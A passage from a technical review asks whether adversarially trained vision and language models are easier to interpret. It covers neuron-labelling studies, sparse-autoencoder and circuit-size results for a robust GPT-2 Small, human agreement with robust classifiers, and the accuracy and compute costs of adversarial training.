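If robust networks are easier to interpret, Gorton and Lewis's explanation is that fewer features share neurons. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people recognise the features that remain. Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes to pixels, which people also ignore, so the patterns the network still uses are more likely to be visible to people.

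The explanations are compatible. In Elimadi's toy networks, adversarial training removed the weak features, which also left fewer features to pack together. But the explanations predict different results in some situations.

| Situation | If less sharing explains readability | If recognisable features explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network has a separate unit for every feature | It is about as readable as a robust network | Many units still have no sensible label |
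| Adversarial training increases the number of features per neuron | Neurons become harder to read | Neurons can still become easier to read |
| A network trains normally on images that keep only a robust network's features | Neurons become easier to read only if crowding falls | Neurons become easier to read even if crowding doesn't fall |

The second situation may be the most practical to test, because Bereska and colleagues seem to have found an example of it in the late layers of ResNet-18. Researchers could have people describe neurons from this network before and after adversarial training, using images at all levels of activation. Other people would then use the descriptions to predict the neurons' responses to new images. If the predictions improved even though crowding had increased, less sharing couldn't explain the improvement.

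The first situation is harder to test because researchers need a reliable way to separate an ordinary network's features. A sparse autoencoder entry that nobody can label might represent a hidden pattern in the photographs, or it might be an error introduced by the autoencoder.

None of the studies described here included these comparisons. In August 2026, Elimadi still listed as an open question whether reduced superposition makes real robust networks meaningfully easier to interpret.

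### Tests of single neurons

The large human study in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* included both an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, partly because earlier work had found that robustness helps with visualising features. People did about equally well on both. The test has weaknesses, but it would probably have shown a clear difference if adversarial training turned mostly meaningless neurons into recognisable ones.

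Adversarial training can change what neurons detect. *Concept-Monitor (2023)* automatically labelled neurons in an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, and found 30 colour detectors in the robust network and 2 in the ordinary one. But in the second-to-last layer, the ordinary network had 15 neurons for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, while the robust network had 1, 3 and 3. A colour detector is easy to label, but it reveals less than a dog detector about how a network recognises dogs. Counting the neurons with clear labels would miss this difference.

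More recent work has mostly used indirect measures, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error or an estimated number of features. These don't measure how well people or language models understand a network's units, and no study from 2024 to 2026 covered here compares that understanding between matched ordinary and robust networks.

### A robust language model

Little of this research has covered language models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports what may be the first comparison of sparse codes and circuits in matched ordinary and adversarially trained language models. Both models started from GPT-2 Small and trained on the same additional billion tokens. For the robust model, half of the training loss came from inputs altered by an attack that changed the vectors that represent tokens, not the words themselves.

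In the main test, the models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Both models were right more than 99% of the time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the other model's, and 26% fewer entries were active at the important words.

Elimadi then looked for the smallest circuit that kept a given share of the model's preference for the right name. Connections outside the circuit carried the values they would have if the names were swapped. The models have 32,491 connections among attention heads, feedforward layers, the input and the output.

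| Share of the preference kept | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuits were smaller than the ordinary model's only when they had to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. This may be because the ordinary model gets the last part of its preference from many small contributions, which adversarial training reduces. The circuit sizes tested roughly doubled at each step, so the true ratio between the two models' circuit sizes at 95% could be anywhere from about 4 to 16.

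The same pattern appeared with a second collection of training text and in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks. But the evidence comes from one small model and one task on which the ordinary and robust versions performed equally well. Nobody labelled the autoencoder entries or explained the circuits, and 2,000 connections are still a lot to read. The results also fit both explanations, since a model could have smaller circuits because its features interfere less or because it uses fewer features.

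### Whether robust networks see what people see

If adversarial training leaves networks with features that people recognise, robust classifiers should sort images more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using 1,008 artificial images that each made two robust classifiers disagree. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

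On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores look worse than they are, because each person's choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers, so their average has to be 50%. However, a classifier with human-like categories would have done much better than the others, and none did.

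Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that were more robust did not agree with people noticeably more often. These images are unusually difficult for robust classifiers because Reznik and colleagues designed them to fool similar ones.

The study didn't include ordinary classifiers, so robust ones could still be more human-like than ordinary ones. In a 2020 experiment that Reznik and colleagues describe, Golan and colleagues made small images on which ordinary and robust classifiers disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust ones. Both findings concern whole categories, and a network could use features that people recognise, such as ears and fur, but combine them differently from a person.

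### The price and the choice of model

Adversarial training can make a model considerably less accurate. Engstrom and colleagues found that it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet categories from 76.1% to 57.9%. On nine broad categories, accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 92.4%. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy when there were few training examples.

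Newer robust classifiers are more accurate. Reznik and colleagues made their images with four of them, which classified between 71.0% and 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The two most accurate have nearly 200 million parameters, several times as many as ResNet-50, so some of the improvement probably comes from size. In the language-model experiment, the robust model did almost as well as the ordinary one at choosing names. At choosing a year later than one in the prompt, it scored 0.44 and the ordinary model scored 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

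Adversarial training also takes longer because each update requires computing a new change to every example. Engstrom and colleagues used seven attack steps per update. If each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Gao and colleagues report 100 to 1,000 times as much for weight-sparse models, although those models have far fewer connections to examine.

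A robust network may also be a poor guide to an ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the two learn fundamentally different features, and the neuron counts in *Concept-Monitor* are consistent with this. The patterns that explain an ordinary classifier's mistake may be the same ones that adversarial training removes.

Researchers could still use a robust model to find ideas to test on an ordinary one, especially if both started from the same trained model. In Elimadi's experiment, for example, they could check whether the connections in the robust model's circuit for choosing names also matter in the ordinary model. But the ordinary model needed about eight times as many connections to reproduce 95% of its preference, so the smaller circuit would probably leave out much of what the ordinary model does.
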